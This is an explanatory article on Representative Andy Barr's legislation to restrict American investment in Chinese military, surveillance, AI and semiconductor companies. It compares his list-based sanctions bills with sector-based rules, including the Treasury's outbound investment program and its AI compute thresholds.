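# Andy Barr on restricting US investment in Chinese AI and chips

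## Who Andy Barr is and what outbound investment controls do

Andy Barr is a Republican from Lexington who has represented Kentucky's 6th congressional district in the US House since January 2013 and will move to the Senate in January 2027. Since 2021 he has sponsored bills to stop American money from reaching Chinese companies that serve China's military and surveillance agencies or develop AI and semiconductors. These bills concern outbound investment, which is money that US persons or firms put into companies abroad, here mainly in China.

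### Why money going out became a security question

Suppose an American venture capital fund buys a tenth of a young chip-design company in Shanghai. The fund takes a seat on the board, helps hire a head of engineering and introduces the founders to customers and later investors. It would need an export licence to send the company restricted chips, software or blueprints. If the Shanghai company bought a stake in an American chip designer, CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, could examine the deal. But until recently, neither export controls nor CFIUS screening covered the fund's purchase of its stake in the Shanghai company.

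*A New National Security Instrument*, an August 2023 analysis by Emily Benson and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this a missing piece in the government's powers. It responded to an executive order in which President Biden told the Treasury to start regulating outbound investment (the resulting programme took effect in January 2025). In a notice published with the order, the Treasury stressed that besides providing money, an American investor can lend a start-up its reputation, advise the managers, open up networks of talent and make the next round of financing easier to raise. A licensing official who looks only at goods, software and technical data would not see these kinds of help.

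It is harder to say how much harm such deals have done. CSIS cited research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that an American company had invested alongside a Chinese company then on the Entity List. The Commerce Department uses that list to bar exporters from supplying certain foreign parties without a licence, but it does not restrict investment in them. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House select committee on China, cited estimates that Americans had put more than $200 billion into Chinese firms with military ties. CSIS thought the figure nearly impossible to confirm because there is almost no data. It also expected the new rules to catch few transactions, and judged the effect of American investment on Chinese AI development to be minimal.

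If CSIS was right about that, the volume of money is a weak argument for controls, and the case for them must rest mostly on the know-how. In July 2023, without waiting for better data, senators voted 91 to 6 to make investors notify the government before completing certain technology deals in countries of concern. They attached the measure to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law.

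In March 2025, Barr spoke at a breakfast of the Ripon Society, a policy group with roots in the Republican Party. According to the society's *Barr Protects U.S. Investments from CCP Influence Through COINS Act*, he said the expectation for several decades was that Western capital would make China more democratic and its economy more liberal, but Beijing instead used the opening "to fuel and fund the Chinese military-industrial complex." He still called America's openness to investment a strategic advantage, warned against copying China, and asked for a way to screen out investment that threatens security. Identifying that investment is hard, and his bills have taken different approaches to it over the years.

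### Naming companies or naming technologies

Under an entity-based approach, the government lists particular companies and restricts dealings with them. One example is the Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC list). An American pension fund may not buy shares in a surveillance-camera maker on that list, but it may buy shares in a rival that makes the same cameras and is not on the list. SDN stands for Specially Designated Nationals, the persons and companies under blocking sanctions. Blocking sanctions are much harsher than the NS-CMIC restrictions because they freeze a company's property under US jurisdiction and bar US persons from nearly all dealings with it.

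A sector-based approach restricts investment in any Chinese company that works on a listed technology, such as software for designing advanced chips. If the rule covered the Shanghai start-up's work, it would apply from the day the company opened. Under an entity-based rule, Americans could invest in the start-up until US officials identified it, gathered evidence and added it to the list of restricted companies.

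With a list, the government investigates companies and the investor only has to look up a name. Under a sector rule, the investor has to find out what the target company's engineers do and decide whether a legal definition covers that work. A loosely written definition can cover harmless businesses as well as dangerous ones.

Barr described both in the Ripon talk because the bill he was promoting, the COINS Act, contained both. Its first part was "entity-based" and relied on blocking sanctions. He said he had added a part on technologies after the select committee on China objected that the first would miss early-stage companies, which venture capital and private equity funds buy into before they go public. Even in that part, he wanted investors to have a clear "green light" for benign technology.

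He also complained about the lists themselves. A Chinese company can be on Commerce's Entity List, or on the Defense Department's section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, without being on the Treasury's NS-CMIC list. An investor can therefore know that Washington has blacklisted a company without knowing whether buying its shares is legal.

### Barr's posts in Congress

Barr's work on China in the House goes back at least to May 2020, when Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, appointed him to the China Task Force. Its job was to recommend how the United States should respond to China's economic, military and technological rise. Barr co-chaired its subgroup on competitiveness and its subgroup on economics and energy.

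Barr's most important seat for outbound investment is on the Financial Services Committee, because much of the legislation that works through the Treasury and the capital markets has to pass through it. In the 2021–22 Congress, he was ranking member (the senior member of the minority party, then the Republicans) of the committee's Subcommittee on National Security, International Development and Monetary Policy. Since early 2023 he has chaired its Subcommittee on Financial Institutions and Monetary Policy, which oversees the Federal Reserve and the other financial regulators. Other Republicans chaired the national security subcommittee's hearings on China in 2024 and 2025.

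In the Congress of 2023–24 Barr also sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee and on the new Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and he was still on the select committee when he gave the Ripon talk. The select committee can investigate and recommend but cannot advance legislation, so its ideas need a sponsor on a committee that can, and Barr was well placed to be one. Foreign Affairs oversees export controls in the House, so chip exports to China and investment in China largely fall under different committees.

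On 3 November 2026, Barr won the Senate seat that Mitch McConnell is giving up. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *2026 General Election* (2026) lists 784,869 votes for Barr and 612,357 for the Democrat Charles Booker in the count of 7 November.

### Barr on AI itself

Barr has talked about AI mostly as an industry in which America should beat China. Before the May 2026 primary, the Lexington Herald-Leader asked the Senate candidates about AI. Horn, in *Kentucky's Senate candidates divided on how to handle artificial intelligence*, found Barr the most bullish of them.

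The main question was federal preemption, or whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI beyond federal standards. The House had passed such a measure in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate dropped it. President Trump then issued an executive order supporting preemption, which still needs an act of Congress to take effect. Barr supported preemption, arguing that Congress has every right to set the rules because AI is interstate commerce, and that a country racing China needs one set of them. Michael Faris, a Republican rival, replied that the United States was already well ahead of China and that preemption was what his opponents' "wealthy donors" wanted. Booker also opposed it. Another Democrat, Logan Forsythe, saw the use of uniform rules but did not trust the Trump administration to write them. The race with China is at best an argument for uniform rules and does not settle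 how strict they should be. Horn quotes Barr on who should write the rules but not on what they should contain.

Barr was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Barr called himself a "free market guy" who would hesitate to have the government step in. He compared AI to the car and the internet, which were also disruptive, and said the long-run gains in productivity "can very well outpace the costs." Booker drew the opposite lesson and argued for a universal basic income. Yet Barr wants the Treasury to tell American investors which Chinese companies they may not buy. Judging by his Ripon talk, he reconciles the two positions by treating national security as an exception to an open market, and that exception has to stay narrow if the rest of the philosophy is to survive.

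His other theme is electricity. *Barr Campaigns on Coal in Eastern Kentucky*, a report by the state's public broadcaster, KET, describes Barr telling voters that coal needs to power the AI boom. He had already raised the idea with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who Barr says "was very interested."

Tate (2026), in *Barr wants to see regulations, decisions on data centers left up to*, reported in September that Barr would leave decisions about data centres to local governments, and that he thinks they can bring construction jobs and tax revenue to places that need both. He would still have Washington decide how companies may build and sell AI. Booker had called for a moratorium on building new data centres. AI came up again on 19 October in what Horsley (2026), in *Iran, gas, AI*, described as the two men's only televised debate.

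Barr has made no known statement on the loss of human control over AI systems or on alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

### The chip-export dispute of 2026

For much of 2026, Congress argued more about chips than about investment. The Trump administration had loosened some export controls, and in May it licensed sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia processor. Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest and reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. More advanced chips were reaching China through third countries. Export rules can allow an American company to sell processors to a Chinese firm even when investment rules bar an American fund from buying a stake in it.

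Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took the lead in the House. "We want to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users," Mast said in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). In March the committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill on tracking chips. By September, when Xi Jinping came to Washington on a state visit, Senate Democrats were pressing for votes on a similar bill and on a second one about chipmaking machines. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, described what each bill would do.

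The tracking bill, from the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that reveals their location, and exporters to report chips that buyers had diverted or tampered with. The other, from the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, would have the Commerce and State departments ask allied countries to keep chipmaking equipment from chipmakers in adversary nations. If an ally declined, American controls would apply to its firms anyway. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, whose lithography machines chipmakers depend on. An industry association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google argued that even the impression of tighter government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. Republican leaders had nonetheless agreed to put both bills into a package of amendments to the NDAA for fiscal 2027, which then stalled until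 after the elections.

Huang resigned on November 12, days after admitting to an affair. Mollenkamp (2026) writes in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that the press identified the woman as an executive at a Singaporean customer of Nvidia and reported that the US government believes she spied for China. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the select committee on China and introduced the COINS Act with Barr, joined the chairs of Foreign Affairs and Intelligence in seeking to question Huang. Moolenaar wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang, one of the strongest opponents of export controls, and through him American policy. By then the proposed Senate package also included a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips to countries of concern.

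Nvidia has since reinstated Huang. On 3 December he testified before the Senate Banking Committee and acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had got the company's advanced chips into China (Bond and Javaid, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). Barr has made no known statement on the affair or on the Cotton and Ricketts bills.

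## Barr's bills to sanction named Chinese companies

Barr's first bills built on a ban that President Trump imposed in November 2020. Executive Order 13959 stopped Americans from buying or selling publicly traded securities of companies that the Defense Department had listed as Communist Chinese military companies. In June 2021 President Biden amended it with Executive Order 14032, which extended the ban to surveillance technology companies and made the Treasury responsible for naming the companies covered. The Treasury names them on its NS-CMIC list.

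Barr set out the weaknesses of this ban in the opening findings of H.R. 760, the *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023*. Americans could still lend a listed company money or do business that added to its earnings. The ban might barely affect a company with no publicly traded securities. Barr instead wanted blocking sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposes by adding a company to the SDN list. These sanctions may also deter foreign firms from dealing with the company.

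### The text, from 2021 to 2023

Barr introduced the first version, H.R. 5326, on 22 September 2021. According to the official summary in The Lobby News' *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2021*, the bill mainly targeted companies that officials had already named as Communist Chinese military companies, either in a report to Congress or in Trump's order. The Treasury could identify others. The President would have had to block a company's property if he found that doing so would address the threat from its financing.

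In January 2022 Barr offered the same scheme as an amendment to the House's China competition bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–31* (2022) requires the President to impose the sanctions only if he determines that they meet "appropriate evidentiary standards" and would help resolve the national emergency that Trump declared in the 2020 order. The President can still waive them by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The only exception is for intelligence work.

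H.R. 760, which Barr introduced on 2 February 2023, kept the same finding and waiver conditions but updated the lists, using the Defense Department's newer section 1260H list and the annex to Biden's order. The President would have had to sanction the companies on both within 180 days of the first new 1260H list after enactment. Barr also added an exception for imported goods.

He then rewrote the bill for the committee vote that September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 760* (2023) dropped the President's own finding from the test and instead required the Treasury to determine that a company knowingly engaged in "significant operations" in China's defence or surveillance technology sector. A company that should have known what it was doing also counted as acting knowingly.

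The Treasury would have had to make this determination at least once a year for every company in the annex to Biden's order, and explain the results to Congress. It would also have had to assess the Chinese companies on four other lists: the 1260H list and Commerce's Entity List, Denied Persons List and Military End User List. If it thought sanctions were not appropriate for some of them, it would have had to tell Congress why. Barr's text did not require these assessments every year. For a company only on the 1260H list, the February text required sanctions once the President made his finding, while the September text required only an assessment.

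The substitute also brought AI into the bill by allowing the Treasury to pay particular attention to companies in that field and seven others, including semiconductors and quantum technology. This affected which companies officials might examine first, but not which ones they could sanction. A Chinese AI laboratory without significant defence or surveillance operations fell outside the bill, however advanced its models were.

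Barr limited each waiver to a year, but the president could renew it by explaining the reasons to Congress. He kept the exceptions for intelligence and imports and added exceptions for law enforcement, official US government business, humanitarian aid, and sales of food, farm commodities, medicine and medical devices. The power to impose sanctions would have ended after seven years, or 30 days after a president ended the emergency.

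Barr called the bill the "most severe set of financial restrictions" the House had ever considered, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Advances China Sanctions Bill Seen as ‘Most Severe’ Ever Considered* (2023). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 760, Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023* (2023) noted that the administration could already block dealings with these companies, and estimated that any additional sanctions would affect few people. The two views are compatible because blocking a company is a severe measure, but the committee's bill left the Treasury to decide which companies met the test. The bill mainly added pressure on the Treasury to make and defend those decisions.

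### What would have changed for SMIC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is a Chinese company that makes chips designed by other firms. Export Compliance Daily reported that the bill could expose companies already facing American investment limits and export licensing, including SMIC and Huawei, to full blocking sanctions.

Under those existing restrictions, an American fund cannot buy SMIC's publicly traded shares. The NS-CMIC listing does not by itself stop the fund from investing privately in a new SMIC factory, although the separate Treasury programme that began in 2025 might. An American bank can make SMIC an ordinary loan and handle its payments. An American toolmaker can ship restricted equipment to SMIC and collect payment if it has a Commerce Department licence.

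Blocking sanctions would stop almost all of this. The fund could not finance the factory, and the bank would have to freeze any SMIC money it held and refuse new business. The toolmaker would need the Treasury's permission even for sales that Commerce had licensed, and for repairs to machines already in SMIC's factories.

Under the exception, the sanctions would not have barred an American electronics company from importing SMIC chips. But it is unclear from Barr's text how the company would have paid for them, because an American bank would have had to freeze any payment to SMIC that it handled.

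It was also uncertain whether SMIC would face blocking sanctions. *Treasury Commerce Target Dozens of Chinese Companies Over Surveillance National Security Concerns* explains that the existing order covers companies that operate or have ever operated in the defence or surveillance sectors, and companies that own or control one. Barr's substitute required a company to have significant operations in those sectors and to know about them. The Treasury could have reviewed SMIC every year, found that it did not meet this higher standard, and left its status unchanged.

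### Barr's reasons

Barr said his 2021 bill would sanction companies "clearly identified" as serving the Chinese Communist Party's military or surveillance work and limit their access to capital (Ripon Advance, *Barr offers bill to thwart real imminent national security threats from China*). Two years later he put more weight on investors, saying the bill used "tested sanctions authorities" and gave global investors "'red light, green light' clarity" (Ripon Advance, *Barr’s Chinese sanctions bill passes one committee; one more to go*).

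The claim about clarity is strongest for the February text, because investors could have seen from the new 1260H list which companies the President might have to sanction within 180 days. The companies could also have seen the list and moved their money. Under the substitute, investors would have had to wait for the Treasury's determination. Once issued, a blocking order leaves little question about which kinds of business are still allowed.

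The tested authorities Barr meant were the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions programmes, and OFAC's long experience of using it. The February findings credited OFAC with evidence that would "routinely withstand challenges in court". Barr dropped those words from the substitute but kept the praise for OFAC's work.

His third reason was that sanctions would affect firms outside the United States. According to WTTL's *Barr Bill to Choke Chinese Capital*, Barr wanted the targets "isolated from the global financial system". A ban on American investment cannot isolate them alone, because investors from other countries can take the Americans' place. Barr made this point at a January 2024 hearing, transcribed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). Matthew Pottinger, a deputy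 national security adviser under Trump, agreed that blocking sanctions would reach beyond the United States. Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in Biden's White House, noted that the existing ban already made purchases a little harder for foreign investors, since they could not use an American bank.

If SMIC were under blocking sanctions and a customer in Singapore paid it in dollars through a bank in New York, the bank would have to freeze the payment. The customer might then look for another chipmaker, even though American law would not require it to. But a payment in yuan between two Chinese banks would not pass through an American bank. Barr's argument is therefore strongest for companies that need dollars or have customers who do.

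### Harrell's objection about telephones

Harrell worried about the same reach that Barr valued. Later in the hearing, Young Kim, a California Republican, asked whether Congress could combine sanctions on named companies with limits on whole sectors. According to SIFMA's *House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2024), a summary by the securities industry's trade association, Harrell saw value in sanctions and wanted the Biden administration to use Trump's order more aggressively. But he said that all of China's mobile carriers were on the Defense Department's list, and that if Washington sanctioned them all, American companies could not do business in China because none of their employees there could use a telephone. Pottinger added that putting companies on the SDN list was a more powerful tool but could be overkill.

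Barr had already used his time for questions and has made no known reply to the telephone example, but his bills partly answer it. Under the February 2023 text, the carriers would have been candidates for sanctions because they were on the 1260H list, but the President could have spared them by not making the required finding or by issuing a waiver. Under the substitute, the Treasury could have concluded that selling phone service to the public was not a significant defence or surveillance operation, or it could have sanctioned the carriers but licensed ordinary calls. Harrell's example is a good argument against automatically sanctioning every company on a list, but none of Barr's bills did that.

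Even after the rewrite, the more damage a sanction would do to American companies, the more reason the Treasury has not to use it. Pottinger told the committee that only 68 companies had gone onto the existing investment blacklist, a tiny share of those he thought were helping China's military. The Treasury had also declined to sanction Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance company, after the leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee asked for a decision.

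Barr found the Treasury's letter on Hikvision "troubling". He said his bill would make the department explain every year why it was not imposing full blocking sanctions on the company. Pottinger thought a yearly requirement would be welcome, but that the difficulty was still getting the Treasury to act. The requirement might make the department more willing to impose sanctions, but the department could also comply by just explaining each year why it hadn't.

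### What became of the bills

H.R. 5326 went to the Foreign Affairs and Financial Services committees on the day Barr introduced it and got no further. ProPublica's *H.R.5326* lists 21 cosponsors, all Republicans. Democrats controlled the House at the time. The 2022 amendment did not become law either.

H.R. 760 did better. According to GovInfo, the government's online document archive, it had no cosponsors until July 2023 and eventually had seven. Two were Democrats, Brad Sherman of California and David Scott of Georgia, who joined the day before the Financial Services Committee met to vote. On 20 September 2023 the committee approved an amended version of Barr's substitute. Ripon Advance reported the vote as unanimous, but it was a voice vote, in which members call out together and the clerk records no names or totals.

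The bill still had to get through the Foreign Affairs Committee, which shared jurisdiction over it. Barr sat on that committee, but its chairman, Michael McCaul of Texas, was promoting his own bill, which restricted investment by sector. GovInfo lists no action by the committee after it received H.R. 760 on the day Barr introduced it.

The Financial Services Committee filed its written report on H.R. 760 on 5 December 2024, more than 14 months after the vote. That was the last action on the bill, which never reached the House floor.

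On 17 December Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which had nearly the same name as Barr's bill. Scott's bill would have barred the companies from foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction instead of freezing their property, as Barr's would have. It would also have prohibited or restricted the American accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions for the companies. Barr had counted on foreign firms to avoid the companies out of caution, without directly threatening the firms' banks.

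Both bills expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. By then Barr had put blocking sanctions into another bill, the COINS Act.

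## Barr's case against restricting whole technology sectors

In June 2023 the Biden administration was drafting an executive order on American investment in Chinese technology. On 13 June, Barr chaired part of a Financial Services Committee hearing with Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary. He asked her to pause the order until Congress had put forward H.R. 760, his bill for sanctions on named companies, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. Yellen said that was up to the President.

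Barr went further that week, saying the committee would look to "block" the order if it resembled a bill from Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, Chalfant (2023) reported in *House Republicans might try to stop Biden's order on China investments*. The bill would have created a government process to screen American investments in Chinese technology sectors. A House version covered sectors from AI and quantum computing to critical minerals and pharmaceutical ingredients. Barr wanted a "precision" approach, with rules that investors could read before they weighed a deal. He called across-the-board decoupling a mistake, and said he had been in touch with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and Larry Fink of BlackRock. The White House wasn't proposing to decouple either, and Yellen had told the hearing that decoupling would be disastrous.

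Barr opposed restricting whole technology sectors, but he thought American investment in China could do harm. He told Yellen that US holdings of Chinese shares and bonds had passed $1.2 trillion, and that tens of millions of Americans could therefore have a financial interest in opposing future sanctions.

### McHenry and the Senate's measure

Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Financial Services Committee, opposed the idea more strongly than Barr did. He told Chalfant that anything beyond designating particular companies or people would break with a century of American practice. In May he had suggested that House appropriators not fund an outbound screening programme.

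Barr gave his reasons at a hearing that September, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Oversight of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2024). He argued that anyone worried about Chinese technology companies should want more Americans in control of them, because Americans in Chinese boardrooms have to obey American sanctions and export controls. He also said that supporters of the new rules had no data and could not name a single real-world example.

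Brad Sherman, the California Democrat who later cosponsored H.R. 760, replied that the Chinese Communist Party does not listen to business lobbyists. But he also worried that if an American finances a Chinese furniture factory, the Chinese investor who would have financed it could put money into AI instead. Paul Rosen, who ran investment security at the Treasury, answered that the administration was concerned about the expertise and reputation that come with American money. That answer is reasonable for a venture capital fund with a board seat but weak for a pension fund that owns a few shares.

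Cornyn and Casey had meanwhile tried to legislate through the defence bill. *Biden Administration Issues Executive Order and Proposals Targeting Outbound Investment in China* identifies their Outbound Investment Transparency Act as the amendment they offered to the NDAA for fiscal 2024. Senators adopted this notification measure in July 2023. It gave officials no new power to stop deals, so it was milder than the screening bill Barr had threatened to fight.

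The final defence act left the measure out. McCaul, the Foreign Affairs chairman, said in January 2024 that he thought Congress "had it done" in the act, but "It got pulled." He did not say who had pulled it. McHenry openly opposed the measure and had a strong say over what the House would pass. It is not known whether Barr had any part in the decision.

### How the Treasury programme works

On 9 August 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency over technologies that countries of concern were developing for military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses. He directed the U.S. Treasury to prohibit some American investments and require notice of others. The order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and its only country of concern was China, including Hong Kong and Macau. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on Executive Order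 Curbing US Tech Investment in China* (2023), McCaul complained that the order excluded existing investments, biotechnology and energy.

The Treasury issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, and the Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025. Congress later wrote most of the programme into law, as Freshfields' *New Outbound Investment Legislation and FAQs* (2026) explains. Investors use the rule to decide for themselves whether a deal is allowed, and no official approves deals in advance.

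The rule binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also take reasonable steps to keep the foreign companies it controls out of prohibited deals. An American manager at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct such a deal, even if all the money is foreign.

If the rule binds the investor, whether it covers a deal depends partly on the deal's form. The rule covers buying a stake in a private company, making a loan that converts into shares, forming a joint venture or building a new plant for the listed kinds of work. It generally does not cover an ordinary bank loan.

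The investor then has to find out what the Chinese company does. Investors cannot invest in a company that develops a quantum computer or makes the most advanced chips. If the company designs or makes less advanced chips, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes. An investor who fails to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry cannot rely on the defense of not having known what the company does.

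The rule classifies AI systems by their purpose and by the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train them.

| What the Chinese company develops | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A system designed only for, or that the company intends for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited, whatever its size |
| Any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
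| A system trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Any other system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice |
| A smaller system intended for cybersecurity applications or for controlling robots | Notice |

If a Shanghai company has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and has no military or surveillance customers in mind, an American fund may buy a stake but must report it. If the company had used ten times as much computing, the fund could not invest. A hotel chain's small customer-service chatbot would normally fall outside the rule.

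Under this sector rule, an investment that would normally require only notice is prohibited if the company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List or the Treasury's NS-CMIC list.

The rule also makes a large exception for publicly traded securities. Americans may buy shares in a Chinese AI developer on a stock exchange, or through an index fund or mutual fund, as long as they get no more than the usual protections for minority shareholders. The separate ban on buying securities of NS-CMIC companies still applies.

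McHenry welcomed this exception. In the House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry Statement on Treasury's Outbound Investment Final Rule* (2024), he credited the Treasury with focusing narrowly on military technologies but said he was still sceptical of a sectoral approach and preferred sanctions. The statement was McHenry's alone; Barr made his fullest known argument on sector rules earlier, at two hearings in January 2024, when the Treasury was still writing the rule.

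### Barr's questions to the Foreign Affairs Committee

McCaul called the first hearing, on 17 January, to build support for H.R. 6349, the Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act. He had introduced it with Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, and the committee had approved it unanimously in November. The bill would have put sector-based restrictions into a statute so that a later president could not simply revoke them. It covered hypersonics and high-performance computing as well as Biden's three fields, and applied to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

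Barr praised the bill's aims. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee transcript, he did not think the two approaches were "necessarily incompatible" and said members were working on "potentially marrying both". McHenry, by contrast, thought the government should not go beyond naming companies. Barr still disputed the claim that a sector-based approach was stronger, and asked Matthew Pottinger, the former Trump adviser, a series of questions.

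Pottinger said a limit on American investment would not necessarily stop Beijing from subsidising a state-owned company. It would not reduce what a Chinese military company earned by selling goods around the world. He said it would stop investors from other countries only if Washington built a coalition.

Barr was right that blocking sanctions could do more to limit a company's sales and foreign investment. The point about subsidies supports his case less, because Beijing could still pay a blocked company in yuan, though the company might find it harder to spend the money abroad.

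Barr then noted that H.R. 6349 exempted investments in publicly traded securities, index funds, mutual funds and venture capital funds, so Americans could keep trading the shares of companies the bill was supposed to deprive of money. Under blocking sanctions, Barr said, "there could be no trading of these securities at all."

This is a fair criticism of the bill, and it also applies to the Treasury's later rule. It fits his worry about the $1.2 trillion, since much of that money was in ordinary shares and bonds. But US rules already barred Americans from buying securities of companies on the NS-CMIC list. The gap Barr had found mostly concerned companies that the Treasury had not named, and his bill would not have closed it until the Treasury named them.

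### A start-up that no one has listed

Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat, raised a hard case for Barr when he asked whether a sanctions approach would catch a young Chinese AI company that only venture capitalists had noticed. Pottinger said it "could easily miss that," because China's AI industry is hard to map and a company's importance can take years to become apparent. Peter Harrell, the former Biden official, thought sanctions would very likely miss the company, because the Treasury does not know all of China's millions of firms. He said a sector rule would probably catch it, and that even if the investment was legal, the investor might have to tell the government about the company.

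Harrell cited SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition that attracted American investment as early as 2017. He said the US government didn't understand until 2019 that SenseTime was taking part in surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. At the same House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, Pottinger cited 4Paradigm, an AI company that received early money from Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital and sold software to the Chinese military to help battalion commanders make decisions.

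These cases also provide the examples that McHenry complained no one could name. Harrell said the Biden administration had catalogued many investments that it thought had later caused harm, but the analysis was confidential and he knew of no public total. The two cases show how an investor can help a company before the government has any reason to put it on a list, though they do not show how common the problem is.

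Barr finished his questions before Schneider spoke and said nothing that day about such a company. Officials can use a list to cut SenseTime off once they know what it does, but they cannot undo two years of advice and introductions. The Treasury's rule handles this problem better, but its computing thresholds are easier to apply to an established laboratory than to a start-up, which often raises its first money before it has trained a large model. An investor in a start-up would have to look more closely at what the founders intended to build.

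### New names and a reluctant Treasury

McCaul's main complaint about lists was that a Chinese company could "change overnight". He said a senior Commerce official had told him that China could respond to a sanction by renaming the company the next day. Harrell pointed to Huawei, the telecommunications company. He said that after the Trump administration restricted exports to Huawei, China set up front companies to get the technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration responded with controls on advanced chip technology for China as a whole.

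Barr conceded that Chinese companies change their names, but he thought the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, was "particularly equipped" to keep up with them, working with the intelligence agencies. Blocking sanctions have an advantage here because they automatically cover any company in which blocked parties own at least half, while the NS-CMIC list has no such rule. Pottinger recalled that when Trump's original investment ban included subsidiaries, its coverage quickly grew from some 40 listed companies to about 1,100. He regretted that Biden had dropped the requirement.

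Automatic coverage works for an openly owned subsidiary, but someone still has to find a front company with a new owner on paper. Pottinger said China had made that harder by shutting down or taking over the research firms that foreigners used to check company ownership. He also said Treasury staff have to drop one problem for another whenever North Korea tests a missile or Russia starts a war.

The Treasury may also know about a company and still decline to block it. It had refused to impose full sanctions on Hikvision, although Americans already could not legally buy the surveillance company's securities. McCaul took this as proof that the "weakness of the sanction model" was the Treasury itself. Barr proposed making officials explain themselves every year. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, thought a new system was not necessarily the solution if the government would not enforce existing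 laws.

Huizenga had a point, since the Treasury would run a sector programme too. But if officials do nothing under a list-based law, Americans can still invest in an unlisted company. A sector rule makes the investment illegal from the start, even if no one at the Treasury has heard of the company, and the government has to act only to punish someone. This is the best argument for McCaul's approach, and requiring a yearly report to Congress does not close the gap in a list-based law.

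### The "yellow light"

Barr's argument about the burden on investors was stronger. On 30 January he took part in a Financial Services subcommittee hearing whose title, "Better Investment Barriers: Strengthening CCP Sanctions and Exploring Alternatives to Bureaucratic Regimes", made its Republican organisers' preference clear. CIO's *Sanctions Experts Tell Congress Chinese Investment Restrictions Should Be More Specific* reports his argument that sectoral restrictions give industry an "ambiguous yellow light", while a list of companies gives investors a clear choice.

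SIFMA's *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), a summary of the hearing, says Barr asked whether a sector-based approach leaves enforcement to the government or to private companies. Richard Ashooh, an executive at the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, said he was unsure and that this uncertainty was the main problem with the approach. Barr's question was a good one, though Lam had a stake in the answer because it sells to the industry that the rules would affect.

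Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican who sits on both committees, had made the same complaint on 17 January. American rules on minerals from African war zones had required his small manufacturing business to sign statements about where its metal came from, though it had no way to trace it. He thought McCaul's bill would create a similar problem and Barr's would not. Harrell replied that a company knows when it is investing in China and presumably knows in which industry.

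Harrell's reply works for a fund buying into a chip factory but less well for AI, which French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, described as part of everything people do. Hill asked whether it would take an army of lawyers to work out what counted. Pottinger admitted that AI was "tricky" and suggested looking at military and intelligence uses and at the power of the underlying model. Harrell, who had worked on Biden's order, said the definition was one of the order's most complicated parts.

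The final rule did roughly what Pottinger suggested. An investor who knows that a company used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model can tell without a lawyer that the investment is prohibited. Investors still face uncertainty when a company will not disclose how much computing it used, or when they have to judge what its founders intend. Barr was therefore right that a sector rule requires more of investors than a list does, but numerical thresholds can remove much of the ambiguity he complained about.

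Thomas Feddo, who had run the Treasury's investment security office under Trump, was Barr's strongest witness. Asked which of the bills before Congress would hit Chinese military and intelligence companies hardest, he chose Barr's. He said Washington had already identified many companies that worked with the Chinese military and should deal with them at once. He argued that technology changes so fast that officials writing sector rules would also be trying to keep up.

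But Feddo also noted that Biden's order set prohibitions and notice requirements rather than creating a screening mechanism. This matters for judging Barr's threat of the previous June, because he had objected to case-by-case review and asked for rules that investors could know in advance. The administration came closer to that than he had feared, although it still defined its restrictions by sector.

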